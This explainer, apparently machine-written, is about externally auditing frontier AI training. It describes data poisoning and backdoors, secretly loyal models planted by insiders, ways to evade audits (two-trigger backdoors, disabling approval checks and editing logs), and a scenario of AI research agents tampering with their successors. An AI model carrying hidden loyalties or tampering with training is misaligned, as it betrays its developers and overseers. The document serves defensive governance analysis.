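# External audit and attestation of how frontier AI labs train their models

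## What it means to audit a training process

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable current general-purpose AI systems. Building a leading one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so only a few companies do it, and outsiders know little about how. In an external audit of training, someone independent of the company checks whether it made its model the way it said it would. The company first writes down a declared process, which specifies the data, code and settings that go into the model and who has to approve what. The model has training-process integrity if the company follows that process, uses nothing else, and nobody makes a secret or unauthorised change.

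Interest in such audits comes from the fear that someone inside an AI company could alter training so that the model secretly works for that person. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a note from the research organisation Forethought, considers attackers who use such models to seize power.

### How a frontier model is made

A language model learns its behaviour through training instead of having it written line by line. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training program adjusts. The program shows the model an example, measures how far the output is from the target, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After billions or trillions of examples, the weights hold whatever the model has learned.

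Developers begin by gathering text, images and code, removing duplicates and harmful material, and putting the rest into a standard format. Anyone who controls this step can add or remove documents, or weaken the filter for harmful material. Outsiders can also tamper with the data by publishing poisoned text where the company will collect it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) reports that in 2025 a lone security researcher, "Pliny the Liberator", planted text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text let users bypass the model's safety guardrails.

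During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across all the training data. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A person with access could change the data mix, the training code, or settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the weights.

Post-training then turns this base model into something useful. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates demonstrations, so an insider would tamper with the demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and a scorer rewards some results and penalises others. The scorer may be people comparing answers or a program that checks a calculation. Anyone who tampers with the scorer changes which behaviour training strengthens, without adding any documents. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies vet post-training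 data less strictly than web data, because they expect attacks from the internet and may underrate the risk from their own staff.

Throughout training, the program saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one moment. Each stage starts from a checkpoint of the previous stage, so an attacker can train a poisoned model separately and replace the checkpoint's weights with that model's.

Few developers publish enough to show how long this chain gets. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents it for six models. The largest was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens, then trained on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material. Next, the team used reinforcement learning to train five separate versions, each in a different domain such as search or tool use, and combined their weights into one model, a step that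 takes a few minutes. A final round of fine-tuning filled the remaining gaps. For all six models, the public record consists of 380 checkpoints, 58 training runs, 21.6 terabytes of training data and 17 code repositories. An auditor would have to account for every step, including the merge, when somebody could in principle add a sixth set of weights without disclosing it.

The chain also includes abandoned runs. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes how developers discarded one continuation of fine-tuning because of a data-splitting error and rebuilt the curriculum. They later restarted from an earlier checkpoint because a technical measure had worsened in the later ones. These were ordinary repairs, but in the records a discarded run and a restart look much like what a saboteur might leave behind, so an auditor needs a record of reasons and approvals as well as files.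 The chain also continues after release, since developers often keep fine-tuning models already in use.

### Secret loyalties, backdoors and insiders

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears. The trigger can be a nonsense string or a feature of the setting, such as signs that the model is writing code for an American government agency.

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, deliberately put into a model, to advance the interests of a particular person or group. In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues distinguish it from overt loyalties, such as those written into a published statement of how the model should behave. A company that openly tells its model to favour the company's own products has created an overt loyalty.

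Backdoors and secret loyalties overlap. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes a scheme in which Kwon and colleagues classify loyalties by how wide a range of situations triggers them and how much latitude the model has in acting on them. A plain backdoor, with one trigger and one fixed action for somebody's benefit, is at the narrow end of both scales. At the wide end, the model judges for itself when and how to help. Banerjee and Aarne reserve the term "secret loyalty" for models at the wide end, which they thought the models of early 2026 were not yet capable enough to be. They also point out that the same tampering could produce either result depending on how capable the model is, so the distinction matters less to an auditor of training than it seems.

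Kwon and colleagues write that researchers can already train simple secret loyalties into openly downloadable models, and that these can escape black-box auditing, which examines only a model's answers. They also cite a frontier model in public use that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions, though that behaviour alone does not prove that anyone intended it.

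An insider is anyone with legitimate access to training, from a junior engineer to the chief executive. Junior staff handle the data and code directly, and their actions attract less notice. Executives can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need, and pressure the internal reviewers who ought to catch them. Because a chief executive can authorise almost anything, a definition of integrity has to exclude secret changes as well as unauthorised ones. In other cases the company is also deceived, and *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* explicitly includes loyalties unknown to the developer. Banerjee and Aarne add a newer threat, an AI model that does research inside the company and tampers with the training of its successor.

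Tampering is harder to find in training than in ordinary software. A malicious change to a conventional program alters its text, so a reviewer can compare versions and ask who wrote the change. Poisoned training data slightly shifts billions of weights, and nobody can read that shift as an instruction. Software engineers can also rebuild a program from its source and compare the result, but two runs of the same training process do not normally produce identical weights.

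Very little poisoned data can be enough to plant a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which Anthropic researchers did so with just 250 malicious documents in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. At about 1,150 tokens each, those documents total about 287,000 tokens. If a filter catches 99.9 per cent of poisoned text, the attacker must supply a thousand times as much, or 287 million tokens, for the same amount to get through. That is 0.00029 per cent of a training set of 100 trillion tokens. This calculation is only illustrative, because it applies a result from fairly small models to one with 5 trillion weights. The assumed catch rate may also be too high. In another attack they describe, an AI judge failed to pick out the poisoned samples even with a full account of the method.

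Crude edits to the weights, such as adding random noise, are easy to detect because they cause a sudden rise in error compared with earlier checkpoints. Even well-hidden poisoning by an insider requires an action such as adding a file, changing a filter or starting a run. Those actions can leave records even when the finished model shows no sign of tampering, which is the main argument for auditing the training process as well as the model.

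### Evaluation, audit, attestation and certification

Suppose a company states that every training run behind its new model followed the process it declared on 1 March. Outsiders could respond in four ways, and people often call all four audits.

Evaluators could test the model's behaviour by giving it questions and tasks and measuring what it does. They might discover that it writes insecure code, but they would not learn whether the company followed the process of 1 March.

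External auditors could check a company's compliance by going through its records, interviewing staff and comparing what they find with the rules the company is supposed to follow. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) describes an audit as a systematic, evidence-based examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims by a qualified party. The audits it proposes cover safety and security across the whole company, including training. The paper uses "evaluation" more broadly than most engineers do, to include analysis of the organisation as well as the model, and reserves "verification" for confirming a specific claim.

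An attestation is narrower than an audit. The company writes down its claim about the 1 March process, and an independent practitioner assesses that claim against stated criteria and signs a conclusion. The conclusion covers only that claim, even if the practitioner does a great deal of auditing to reach it.

In certification, a recognised body declares that a company or product meets a published standard, usually for a fixed term. A certificate is easy to understand, but it can go out of date because a developer may retrain its model long before the certificate expires. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them stop holding.

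### The parts of an attestation

Accountants already have rules for attesting to things other than financial statements. One US set is *AT Section 101*, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies. The international counterpart is ISAE 3000, which the Malaysian Institute of Accountants has issued as *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022). Neither is about AI, but *AT Section 101* lists systems, processes and compliance with laws among the possible subjects of an attestation, so a training process qualifies in principle.

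Someone has to make the assertion and answer for it, and for a training process that would be the company's management. Management cannot base the assertion solely on the auditor's testing. If management hires the auditor and then refuses to put the assertion in writing, the auditor must treat this as a limit on the scope of the work and may have to withhold an opinion.

The practitioner must be independent and know the subject. Specialists can supply part of that knowledge, and would have to, because few accountants can read a training log. The practitioner still needs to understand enough to tell the specialists what to find out and to judge whether they found it out. The users are the people who will rely on the report, perhaps a regulator, an insurer or a government customer.

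Under the PCAOB text, the criteria for an attestation must be objective, measurable, complete and relevant, and a practitioner should decline the work if they are too vague to yield reasonably consistent measurements. "The company trained its model responsibly" would fail this test, but "No dataset entered a training run without two recorded approvals" could pass. A company may write its own criteria, but the practitioner has to judge whether they are suitable. A self-serving set would probably fail the completeness requirement. For example, a rule about datasets that ignores the scorer in reinforcement learning leaves out something that could change the conclusion. Users must also be able to see the criteria. If only certain parties may see them, only those parties may use the report, so a developer that keeps its declared process secret could not get an attestation meant for the public.

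Evidence from independent sources outside the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside it, and what the practitioner inspects or recomputes is more reliable than what staff say. Independent evidence about training is scarce because nearly all the records come from the developer's own systems. If the developer rents its chips, the provider's usage records would be one exception.

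The practitioner must also decide which errors are material, meaning serious enough to influence a reasonable user. In accounts this often depends on the size of the error, but in training it cannot, because 250 documents among billions may have a decisive effect on the model. The PCAOB text asks for qualitative as well as quantitative judgement. The practitioner then issues a written conclusion, which may be clean, qualified by exceptions or adverse, or states that they cannot reach one.

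### Levels of assurance

A practitioner can offer reasonable or limited assurance, but not certainty. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, and gives a positive opinion that the runs followed the declared process in all material respects. For limited assurance, the practitioner tests less, accepts more risk, and says only that nothing came to light to suggest the runs departed from that process in a material way. The PCAOB text uses the terms "examination" and "review" for two similar levels.

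Reasonable assurance and a review differ more in the work they require than in their wording. Under the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text, reasonable assurance requires the practitioner to study the company's internal controls over the claim and to confirm that they are in place by doing more than asking the people responsible. The practitioner must also test whether the controls worked if no other procedure can supply enough evidence. That condition would probably almost always hold for training, because inspecting a finished model cannot establish who approved its data. A review under the PCAOB text generally consists of inquiries and consistency checks, so an insider with a coherent story could pass one.

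Brundage and colleagues propose a finer scale for frontier AI, with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They estimated the readiness dates in January 2026, and the dates for the top two levels depend on heavy investment.

| Level | Typical work | Can it catch undisclosed training runs? | Expected readiness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; mostly testing the model from outside | No | Already feasible |
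| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to systems, samples of logs, staff interviews | No | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access and continuous monitoring | Major ones, if the accounting of computing power is adequate | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks and several independent teams | Even relatively small ones | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

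The third column matters most for insider tampering. A secret loyalty is a deliberate deception, and Brundage and colleagues say that the two lower levels are better at finding mistakes than fraud. An assurance level describes only how well founded a conclusion is, so an auditor could reach very high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

### Process integrity and model safety

An audit of the training process, at any level of assurance, cannot establish that the model is good, because a company can follow its declared process exactly and still produce a bad one. A corrupted process can also produce a model that looks sound, so inspecting the model may not reveal the corruption.

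Training can produce bad results even when everyone carries it out as planned and nobody tampers with it. One such result is misalignment, which *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) defines as a model's goals and behaviour departing from what humans intended. A milder unwanted side effect appeared in *K2-Horizon*, where extensive training on long tasks left the small models prone to repetitive loops and the team added a short corrective stage. The planted text in DeepSeek R1's training data raises a harder problem. Banerjee and Aarne rightly count the episode as an attack on the model's integrity. Yet if a developer's declared process is to collect public code, filter it and train on it, an auditor could still attest that the developer followed that process, even though planted text got through. Stricter criteria for the filter would reduce this problem, but by Banerjee and Aarne's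 own figures no realistic filter would eliminate it.

In the opposite case, an insider plants a backdoor that needs two triggers at once and makes sure that one of them never occurs in the company's own tests. The model passes every evaluation, and only its training records could reveal the tampering. A broken process can also be harmless. An engineer who skips a required approval to save time, but trains on perfectly good data, has still breached the declared process. The practitioner would have to weigh that exception without being able to tell from the missing approval alone whether it had affected the model.

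## Who has proposed outside verification, and what they asked for

Two publications from 2024 provided a basis for auditing how models are trained, although neither was about secret loyalties. Casper and colleagues published a conference paper whose title states its conclusion, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. The research organisation RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, a framework for preventing model theft. Banerjee and Aarne point out that nobody has written an equivalent framework for integrity attacks, in which the attacker changes the model instead of stealing it.

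### Forethought: audit the model, the data and the code

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar asked for audits that look specifically for secret loyalties in AI systems. They argue that anyone seizing power has had to persuade soldiers and officials, who can refuse, but that AI systems could replace these people. Systems secretly loyal to one person could pass a military's security tests and act for that person once in service.

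The three authors think the most likely culprit is an executive at a leading AI company, and they describe how the plan could work without any human employee needing to know. The executive replaces research staff with AI systems that follow orders, then tells those systems to make the next generation of models secretly loyal. Those models pass the loyalty on to the models they build, and eventually a loyal model designs or runs military equipment.

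Forethought accepted that training a model to deceive would have been very difficult to do unnoticed in April 2025, because it took a lot of technical work and the deception was basic and easy to discover. Automated research would make it easier to hide by removing the human witnesses. Auditors would also be at a disadvantage, because the company's AI might be much better than theirs and detection might require more access than the company allows.

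The proposal would therefore give auditors extensive access. In an "alignment audit", an investigation into whether a model has hidden objectives, they would see the model's internals and its training data. Ideally they would also see the training code, the code that generated the data, that code's detailed change history, and other relevant logs. Instilling a sophisticated secret loyalty may require very specific techniques, which are much easier to notice with full details of the code and data. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) later gave this some experimental support. Monitoring the dataset reliably picked out poisoned samples, while questioning the model mostly failed.

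Forethought would prefer that independent third parties do the auditing, but if a company refuses them full access, it would accept internal teams seeing more than outsiders. That is a large concession when the suspect is the chief executive, because the internal teams work for the chief executive.

Governments would require these measures through procurement terms, regulation and legislation. They would also build up technical staff in the executive and the legislature to oversee the companies. Checks made when a military buys a model could come too late, because models that the company uses only internally might already be loyal by then and could try hard to pass the tests.

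All of this is a search for a hidden objective, which differs from attesting that every run followed a declared process. Forethought comes closer to attestation in another recommendation, that AI companies disclose their safeguards against coups and that auditors have deep enough access to verify that the disclosures are accurate and any redactions appropriate. Its suggested safeguards include dividing the development work between teams, having several people review all code, and storing a hash of the finished weights in several places. An auditor could check each of these against records, but the proposal doesn't specify criteria for doing so or how much evidence would be enough.

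The three authors concede that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards. They still expect the safeguards to help, because many people might try to seize power only if they had an easy opportunity.

### Audits of how a company adopts a model

Banerjee's *Secretly Loyal AIs* (October 2025) drew heavily on Forethought's work but picked a different step for outsiders to inspect, the point at which a company adopts a model as the main one its staff use. A researcher may find it fairly easy to tamper with a private copy of a model, but getting the company to adopt that copy is much harder. Banerjee guesses that the easiest way would be to persuade colleagues by giving the tampered model some real improvement. The essay therefore recommends an approval process with a log that nobody can alter, sign-off by independent teams, and regular external audits.

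This is one item in a long list of safeguards, and Banerjee doesn't say who the auditors would be or whether a law should require them. It does give an auditor two questions with definite answers, namely whether the people named in the declared process approved this model and whether it is the model now in use. But reviewers can sincerely approve a model that somebody has already poisoned. Banerjee also warns that one known method can pass a trait to a model through innocuous-looking data, so even auditors with the training logs would not notice.

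### Banerjee and Aarne: standards and exercises

In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne describe four kinds of attacker: nation-states, insiders, terrorist groups and misaligned AI agents. They consider nation-states the most likely to attack, since they have the money, the skill and a strategic reason, and rate insiders and terrorist groups as moderately likely. Among insiders they single out executives, who might face unprecedented temptation if AI capabilities suddenly jumped. They cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen's emissions fraud as precedents for concentrated power without accountability.

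They group the defences into four approaches:

- **AI infrastructure security** protects the systems that hold the weights, data and filters, using access controls and logs that resist tampering.
- **Data auditing** combines filters that look for poisoned text with records of where the data came from.
- **Model auditing and evaluation** examines the model itself, including its checkpoints.
- **AI control** assumes that some tampering may get through, and relies on monitoring and restricting the model in use.

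Two of the four have "auditing" in their names, but the developer could do most of this work itself.

Banerjee and Aarne ask the US government to organise red team exercises, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses, and to write voluntary security standards through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They also want a centre where AI companies and security agencies share intelligence about threats, and new government research programmes on detecting and preventing tampering. They prefer voluntary standards to "mandatory auditing requirements", and none of their recommendations would require a company to undergo an external audit of its training.

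The exercises are the closest to outside verification. Teams from the intelligence agencies would try to break into data stores, computing clusters and development systems, while private security firms would try to corrupt a model. One or two companies would volunteer for a pilot, and two or three more could join in the second year. Participation could become mandatory by the third year for developers that hold large federal contracts or count as critical infrastructure. Such an exercise can show that an insider could have tampered with training, but not whether anyone did, especially as the security firms would attack replica systems to avoid ruining a real training run.

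The NIST standards would cover much of what an auditor of training needs, including records of data provenance, version control, approval by more than one person, and ways to prove to users that a developer trained a model on a particular specification of its behaviour. But management would decide whether to adopt them. Banerjee and Aarne also define the three proposed levels of protection by the attacker's resources, from about ten people with up to $1 million to a thousand people with nearly $1 billion. That scale does not account for a chief executive who can override a control. Government buyers could press management to adopt the standards by insisting on them, but this would not affect a company that does not need those contracts.

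Other work from 2026 relies on outside auditors even less. In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues argue that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with overt loyalties, but that secret ones need technical solutions. Banerjee returned to the subject in May 2026 with *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, which suggests monitoring what staff tell AI systems to do. An attacker would probably order an automated AI researcher to plant the loyalty, and would have to do so in something close to plain language. Monitoring those conversations would be easier than monitoring the AI. However, the company would normally keep the logs on its own systems, and an executive who can bypass monitoring could presumably keep some conversations out of them. An outside auditor would be most useful for checking that the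 logs are complete.

The same essay describes a check that needs no access to training. A government could buy models from several companies and have the models check each other's work, since one attacker is unlikely to have corrupted them all. This would stop working if one company pulled far ahead, which Banerjee thinks is more likely than not.

| Proposal | What would be inspected | Inspector | Compulsory? | Level of detail |
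| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forethought, April 2025 | Model internals, training data, code, change history and logs | Ideally independent third parties | Yes, through procurement, regulation and legislation | Lists the access needed, but no criteria |
| Banerjee, October 2025 | How a company approves and deploys a new model | External auditors, otherwise unspecified | Left open | One item in a list of safeguards |
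| Banerjee and Aarne, 2026 | Security of development systems, and a replica training pipeline | Intelligence agencies and private security firms | Voluntary at first, possibly mandatory for some developers by year three | Phased programme with named agencies |
| *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, May 2026 | Conversations between staff and AI systems | Mainly the company itself | Left open | Explains the reasoning, but sets out no procedure |

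### How urgent is the problem?

The sceptical case draws on the proponents' own arguments. Banerjee wrote in 2025 that planting a loyalty in Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model of that year, would gain an attacker nothing valuable because the model was not intelligent enough to advance anyone's interests, so a sensible attacker would wait. If a model cannot pass its loyalty on to its successors, the attacker has to tamper with each of them and risks discovery every time. Even the first model able to pass it on might need so much time and computing power that somebody would notice.

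People also disagree about how hard the training would be. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats*, a 2026 online post, says a loyalty that works across many situations is probably harder to instil, because the model has to understand what would help the person or group it serves in circumstances it has never met. A commenter disagreed strongly, arguing that a model told in one sentence to serve a well-known political party would already know what that party wanted. The commenter is probably right that knowledge is not the obstacle. But anyone with access to a prompt can read the instruction in it, so the example does not show that an attacker could train the same loyalty into a model without leaving evidence.

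For an auditor of training, secret loyalties differ greatly from accidental misalignment because a secret loyalty has a culprit whose actions may have left records. That difference is a reason to give them separate attention, despite the objection at the start of *How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer* that researchers have already spent a decade on AI with hidden goals. Banerjee's May 2026 essay adds that once investigators trace a loyalty to a particular researcher, the company can shut that person out and train again with more confidence.

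Evidence from 2026 has weakened the sceptics' case on timing. In Forethought's note on data poisoning, Davidson says the danger begins when AI matches human experts in AI research and development. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents led 26 per cent of that work at Anthropic in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and people review about 50 of them. Frontier companies expect AI agents to run the whole research and development process without human direction or approval in 2027 or 2028.

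Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report to the US government, under a common standard, how much research, review and decision-making they have handed to AI. They are worried about AI escaping human control rather than people secretly commanding it. Those figures would also be relevant to secret control, because Forethought's scenario depends on AI doing research that no employee watches. People still make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model, so there are still some human witnesses.

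Supporters of early action reply that controls take years to build and must exist before the dangerous capability does. The proposed timetables support this. If Banerjee and Aarne's exercises began in 2027, no company would have to take part before 2029. The two higher levels of protection in their standards need further research. The top assurance level on Brundage and colleagues' scale may be ready in late 2027 at the earliest.

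Companies could adopt some controls sooner. Banerjee thought in 2025 that the cybersecurity measures needed little new research and that the main obstacle was getting companies to adopt them. But extra approvals slow researchers down, and Forethought notes that a court could demand a company's logs as evidence against it. A company that doubts the threat may reasonably put off the most burdensome measures. Record-keeping is harder to postpone, because an auditor in 2029 cannot inspect logs that the company didn't keep in 2027. In May 2026 Banerjee was not confident that the leading companies were putting the necessary monitoring, logging and security in place.

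## How financial and security controls are attested

Forethought wants auditors to verify the safeguards that AI companies disclose, but gives no method for deciding whether a safeguard works. Accountants already have a method for assessing internal controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent or detect errors and misconduct. They apply it to the financial controls of US-listed companies under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, and to the security controls of technology companies for SOC 2 reports.

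### The Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after accounting failures at companies such as Enron and WorldCom led to bankruptcies that hurt thousands of shareholders and employees. Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to personally certify the company's financial reports. They must also confirm that they have evaluated the controls behind those reports and told the auditors about serious deficiencies. Under section 906, an executive who wilfully certifies a false report faces a fine of up to $5 million and up to 20 years in prison, according to *SOX Compliance Requirements for Public Companies*.

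Under Section 404(a), management must state in each annual report whether the company's controls over financial reporting were effective at the end of its financial year. Under 404(b), the company's outside auditor must also attest to those controls. Every public company must comply with 404(a), but many are exempt from 404(b). According to the US Government Accountability Office's review *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), the exemptions cover companies with less than $75 million of shares in public hands, and those with up to $700 million if their annual revenue is below $100 million. "Emerging growth companies", with revenue below $1.235 billion, are exempt for at most five years.

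Management usually assesses its controls against a framework from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a group of US accounting and finance associations. The framework divides internal control into five components: the control environment (including the integrity of top management), risk assessment, control activities (such as approvals), information and communication, and monitoring. Each company designs its own specific controls, such as rules on who must approve an invoice, and management and the auditor both use the framework to judge them.

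The auditor follows the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, a standard from 2007, and has to find out whether the company has a material weakness. This is a flaw in the company's controls serious enough that they could fail to prevent or detect a material error in the accounts. A single material weakness makes the controls as a whole ineffective. The auditor examines the accounts at the same time but gives a separate opinion on them, because they may be correct even if the company has a material weakness.

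### Following one control through an audit

Suppose a software company uses a billing program to calculate how much subscription revenue to record each month. As a change-management control, the company requires a second engineer to approve every change to that program before it goes live.

The auditor starts from the financial statements and works down to the controls. Revenue is a large account and tempting to inflate, so the auditor asks what could go wrong with it. For example, an engineer might alter the billing program to count cancelled subscriptions. Under AS 2201, the auditor should focus on the highest-risk areas and bear in mind that controls are usually more likely to miss fraud than honest error. The auditor can skip testing any control whose failure could not plausibly lead to a material misstatement.

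The auditor next does a walkthrough, following one sale from the customer's order into the company's financial records and using the same documents and systems as the staff. The auditor could do the same with one change to the billing program, from the first request to its release. At each important point, the auditor asks the people involved what the procedure requires of them, then asks about other cases. An employee may mention that urgent weekend fixes skip approval, which the auditor would not learn from the written procedure.

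To test the control's design, the auditor considers whether it would work if competent people with the right authority followed it. The design would fail if engineers could approve their own changes, or if an administrator could copy new code straight onto the live system. A thorough walkthrough usually gives enough evidence for this step.

Staff may ignore a well-designed control, so the auditor also tests whether it works in practice. The auditor takes a sample of the year's changes and checks that each was approved before release by someone with the authority and competence to approve it. The PCAOB standard ranks tests by how much evidence they ordinarily produce, from least to most: asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents, and repeating the control. Asking staff is not enough on its own. To repeat the control here, the auditor's own specialist could review a change that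 the second engineer approved. Auditors should also vary their tests from year to year so that staff cannot predict them.

If four changes went live without approval, the auditor has to judge how serious the lapses are, because a control can count as effective even if it sometimes fails. The severity depends on whether there is a reasonable possibility of a misstatement getting through and on how large it could be, not on whether one did. The auditor also looks for compensating controls. If finance staff compare recorded revenue with cash received each month, closely enough to catch a material error, the missing approvals may matter much less.

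The auditor reports an ordinary deficiency in a company's controls to management in writing. The auditor must also report a significant deficiency, which is more serious, to the audit committee, the directors who oversee financial reporting. If the auditor finds a material weakness, the most severe kind, it must give an adverse opinion on the controls, even if every figure in the accounts is right.

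The opinion covers the controls as of the last day of the financial year. If management replaces a broken control in September and the new one runs long enough to test, the auditor doesn't need to test the old one for this opinion. This rule is reasonable for accounts, since the auditor also examines the whole year's figures. It would be a poor rule for AI training, because a model trained in June under the broken control could still be in use in December.

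### Management override

Approval by a second engineer offers little protection if the chief executive can order both engineers to release a change and keep quiet about it. Auditors call it management override when senior people set aside controls that bind everyone else. According to GAO, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners reported in 2024 that a lack of internal controls was the most common contributor to fraud, at 32 per cent, followed by override of existing controls, at 19 per cent.

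Under AS 2201, the auditor must evaluate the company's controls against management override. These include controls over late or unusual ledger entries, related-party transactions, and estimates that depend on management's judgement, which are where executives can most easily falsify accounts. The auditor also assesses the integrity of top management and whether the board or audit committee exercises real oversight. Any fraud by senior management, however small, is an indicator of a material weakness because it casts doubt on the people who run the other controls.

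The audit committee matters most here because its members don't report to the chief executive. A chief executive who dominates the board can weaken that check, and the auditor can then do little more than report the problem or resign.

### SOC 2 reports

SOC stands for System and Organization Controls. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes the criteria for SOC 2, and only licensed accounting firms can issue SOC 2 reports. Large business customers routinely demand one before signing a contract, according to Secureframe, which sells compliance software.

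The report begins with management's description of the system, which covers the service, the software and equipment used to provide it, the people and procedures involved, and the system's boundaries. Management also signs an assertion that the description is fair and that the controls meet the criteria. The accounting firm then gives its opinion on both.

Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* lists five categories of trust services criteria: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every report covers security, and management chooses whether to add the others. The current criteria date from 2017, with guidance revised in 2022. The AICPA has proposed an update and is taking comments until mid-January 2027, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

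A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. For a Type 2 report, the accounting firm also tests whether the controls operated over a period, often six or twelve months, and lists each test with its result. A Type 2 report would suit AI training better than a Type 1 report or a Sarbanes-Oxley opinion, because the period could cover all of a model's development.

When a test finds that a control did not work as described, the firm records an exception. For example, one of 25 former employees in its sample might have kept access to a system for nine days after leaving. The opinion can stay clean if other controls still meet the relevant criterion. If they don't, the firm issues a qualified opinion, which says that the controls met the criteria except in the stated respect. Very serious and widespread failures lead to an adverse opinion. A customer who checks only that a supplier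 has a SOC 2 report won't learn which type of opinion the firm gave or what exceptions it recorded.

Management also defines the system's boundary, so an AI company could get a clean report on the service it sells while leaving out the computing cluster where it trains its models. The "processing integrity" category seems the closest match for training, since it covers whether processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised. But the company would first have to define what counts as accurate or authorised processing in a training run, because the criteria do not.

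### Access and change management

Access controls determine who can reach a system and what they can do there. To test them, an auditor compares the list of accounts with the list of current staff. The auditor also checks who approved each person's access, how quickly the company removed it when they left or changed roles, and whether anyone has conflicting permissions, such as an engineer who can both write a change and approve it.

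Of the controls that accountants already test, access and change-management controls come closest to what AI training needs. An auditor could test who can change the data, filters, scorer or checkpoints much as they would for a billing program. The SOC 2 criterion on change management already covers changes to data, infrastructure and procedures as well as software, so it could extend to datasets and training settings with little rewriting.

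However, approvals would be weaker evidence in model training. A signature on a dataset of several trillion tokens shows that someone authorised the data, but not that they knew what was in it. Changes are also harder to define, because researchers run many experiments and only later decide which results will feed into the final model, whereas a billing program goes live at a definite moment.

Automation could help with the number of approvals. A company might program its cluster to refuse any training run that lacks two recorded approvals. Under AS 2201, automated controls generally count as lower risk than manual ones, provided that the controls over the underlying computer systems are effective. That condition would be hard to meet, because an administrator who can switch off the check, start a run and edit the log could train a model without approval and hide it. The auditor would have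 to spend less time on individual approvals and more on the few people with that access.

### Restatements, fraud and cost

A restatement is a company's correction of accounts it has already published. If attestation of controls works, companies that undergo it should have fewer restatements, and auditors should often report weak controls before accounting errors come to light.

GAO examined 100 restatements from 2022 and 2023 and found that management had cited ineffective controls in 93 of them. A high share is to be expected, because a restatement to correct a material error is itself an indicator of a material weakness under AS 2201, which gives a company that restates its accounts a strong reason to declare its controls ineffective afterwards. Among the 56 companies exempt from 404(b), 73 per cent cited both ineffective controls and material weaknesses, compared with 59 per cent of the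 44 non-exempt companies. GAO cautions that the sample does not represent companies in general.

Restatement rates allow only a rough comparison between companies that need an auditor's attestation and those that are exempt. Between 2014 and 2016, an average of 2.5 per cent of small exempt companies made a material restatement each year, compared with 2.7 per cent of the medium-sized companies that needed attestation. The rate was 1.5 per cent for the largest companies and 4 per cent for emerging growth companies, which are exempt but also generally younger. Size and age could easily explain the differences. The similar rates for small and medium-sized companies give no sign of a large benefit from attestation, though small companies might restate less often because nobody examines them as closely.

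A 2023 study that GAO reviewed measured how often auditors gave early warning of weak controls at companies that later restated their accounts. It covered companies that had an auditor's opinion on their controls. In 34 per cent of cases, the auditor had given an adverse opinion while the accounts were wrong or in the year before. In the other 66 per cent, the auditor had given a favourable opinion and revised it only after the problem became public.

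Fraud shows a similar pattern. In a 2017 study of 127 fraud cases, auditors had reported material weaknesses beforehand in 36, or 28 per cent. Those reports helped to predict which companies' frauds would come to light within three years, so a material weakness is a useful warning sign, but a clean opinion is much weaker evidence of honesty. The fraud figures matter most for secret loyalties. Most of the research on restatements is about mistakes, since only about 3 per cent of restatements between 2013 and 2022 involved fraud.

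Cunningham (2025), in testimony to a House of Representatives subcommittee, argued that the strength of a company's controls does not determine whether its accounts are correct. He objected to the Act giving audits of controls the same status as audits of accounts. This objection has less force for AI training, where testing the finished model would have to take the place of auditing accounts and is a poor substitute.

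The costs are easier to measure, though auditors rarely bill separately for 404(b). GAO found that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 per cent, in the year a company lost its exemption. Companies also have internal costs, which in a 2023 survey by the consultancy Protiviti averaged about $700,000 for those with one location and $1.6 million for those with ten or more. One audit committee member told GAO that the hours auditors spent testing controls at a company had grown from 3,000 in 2012 to 8,000 in 2024, and that fees had risen from about $900,000 to $3 million.

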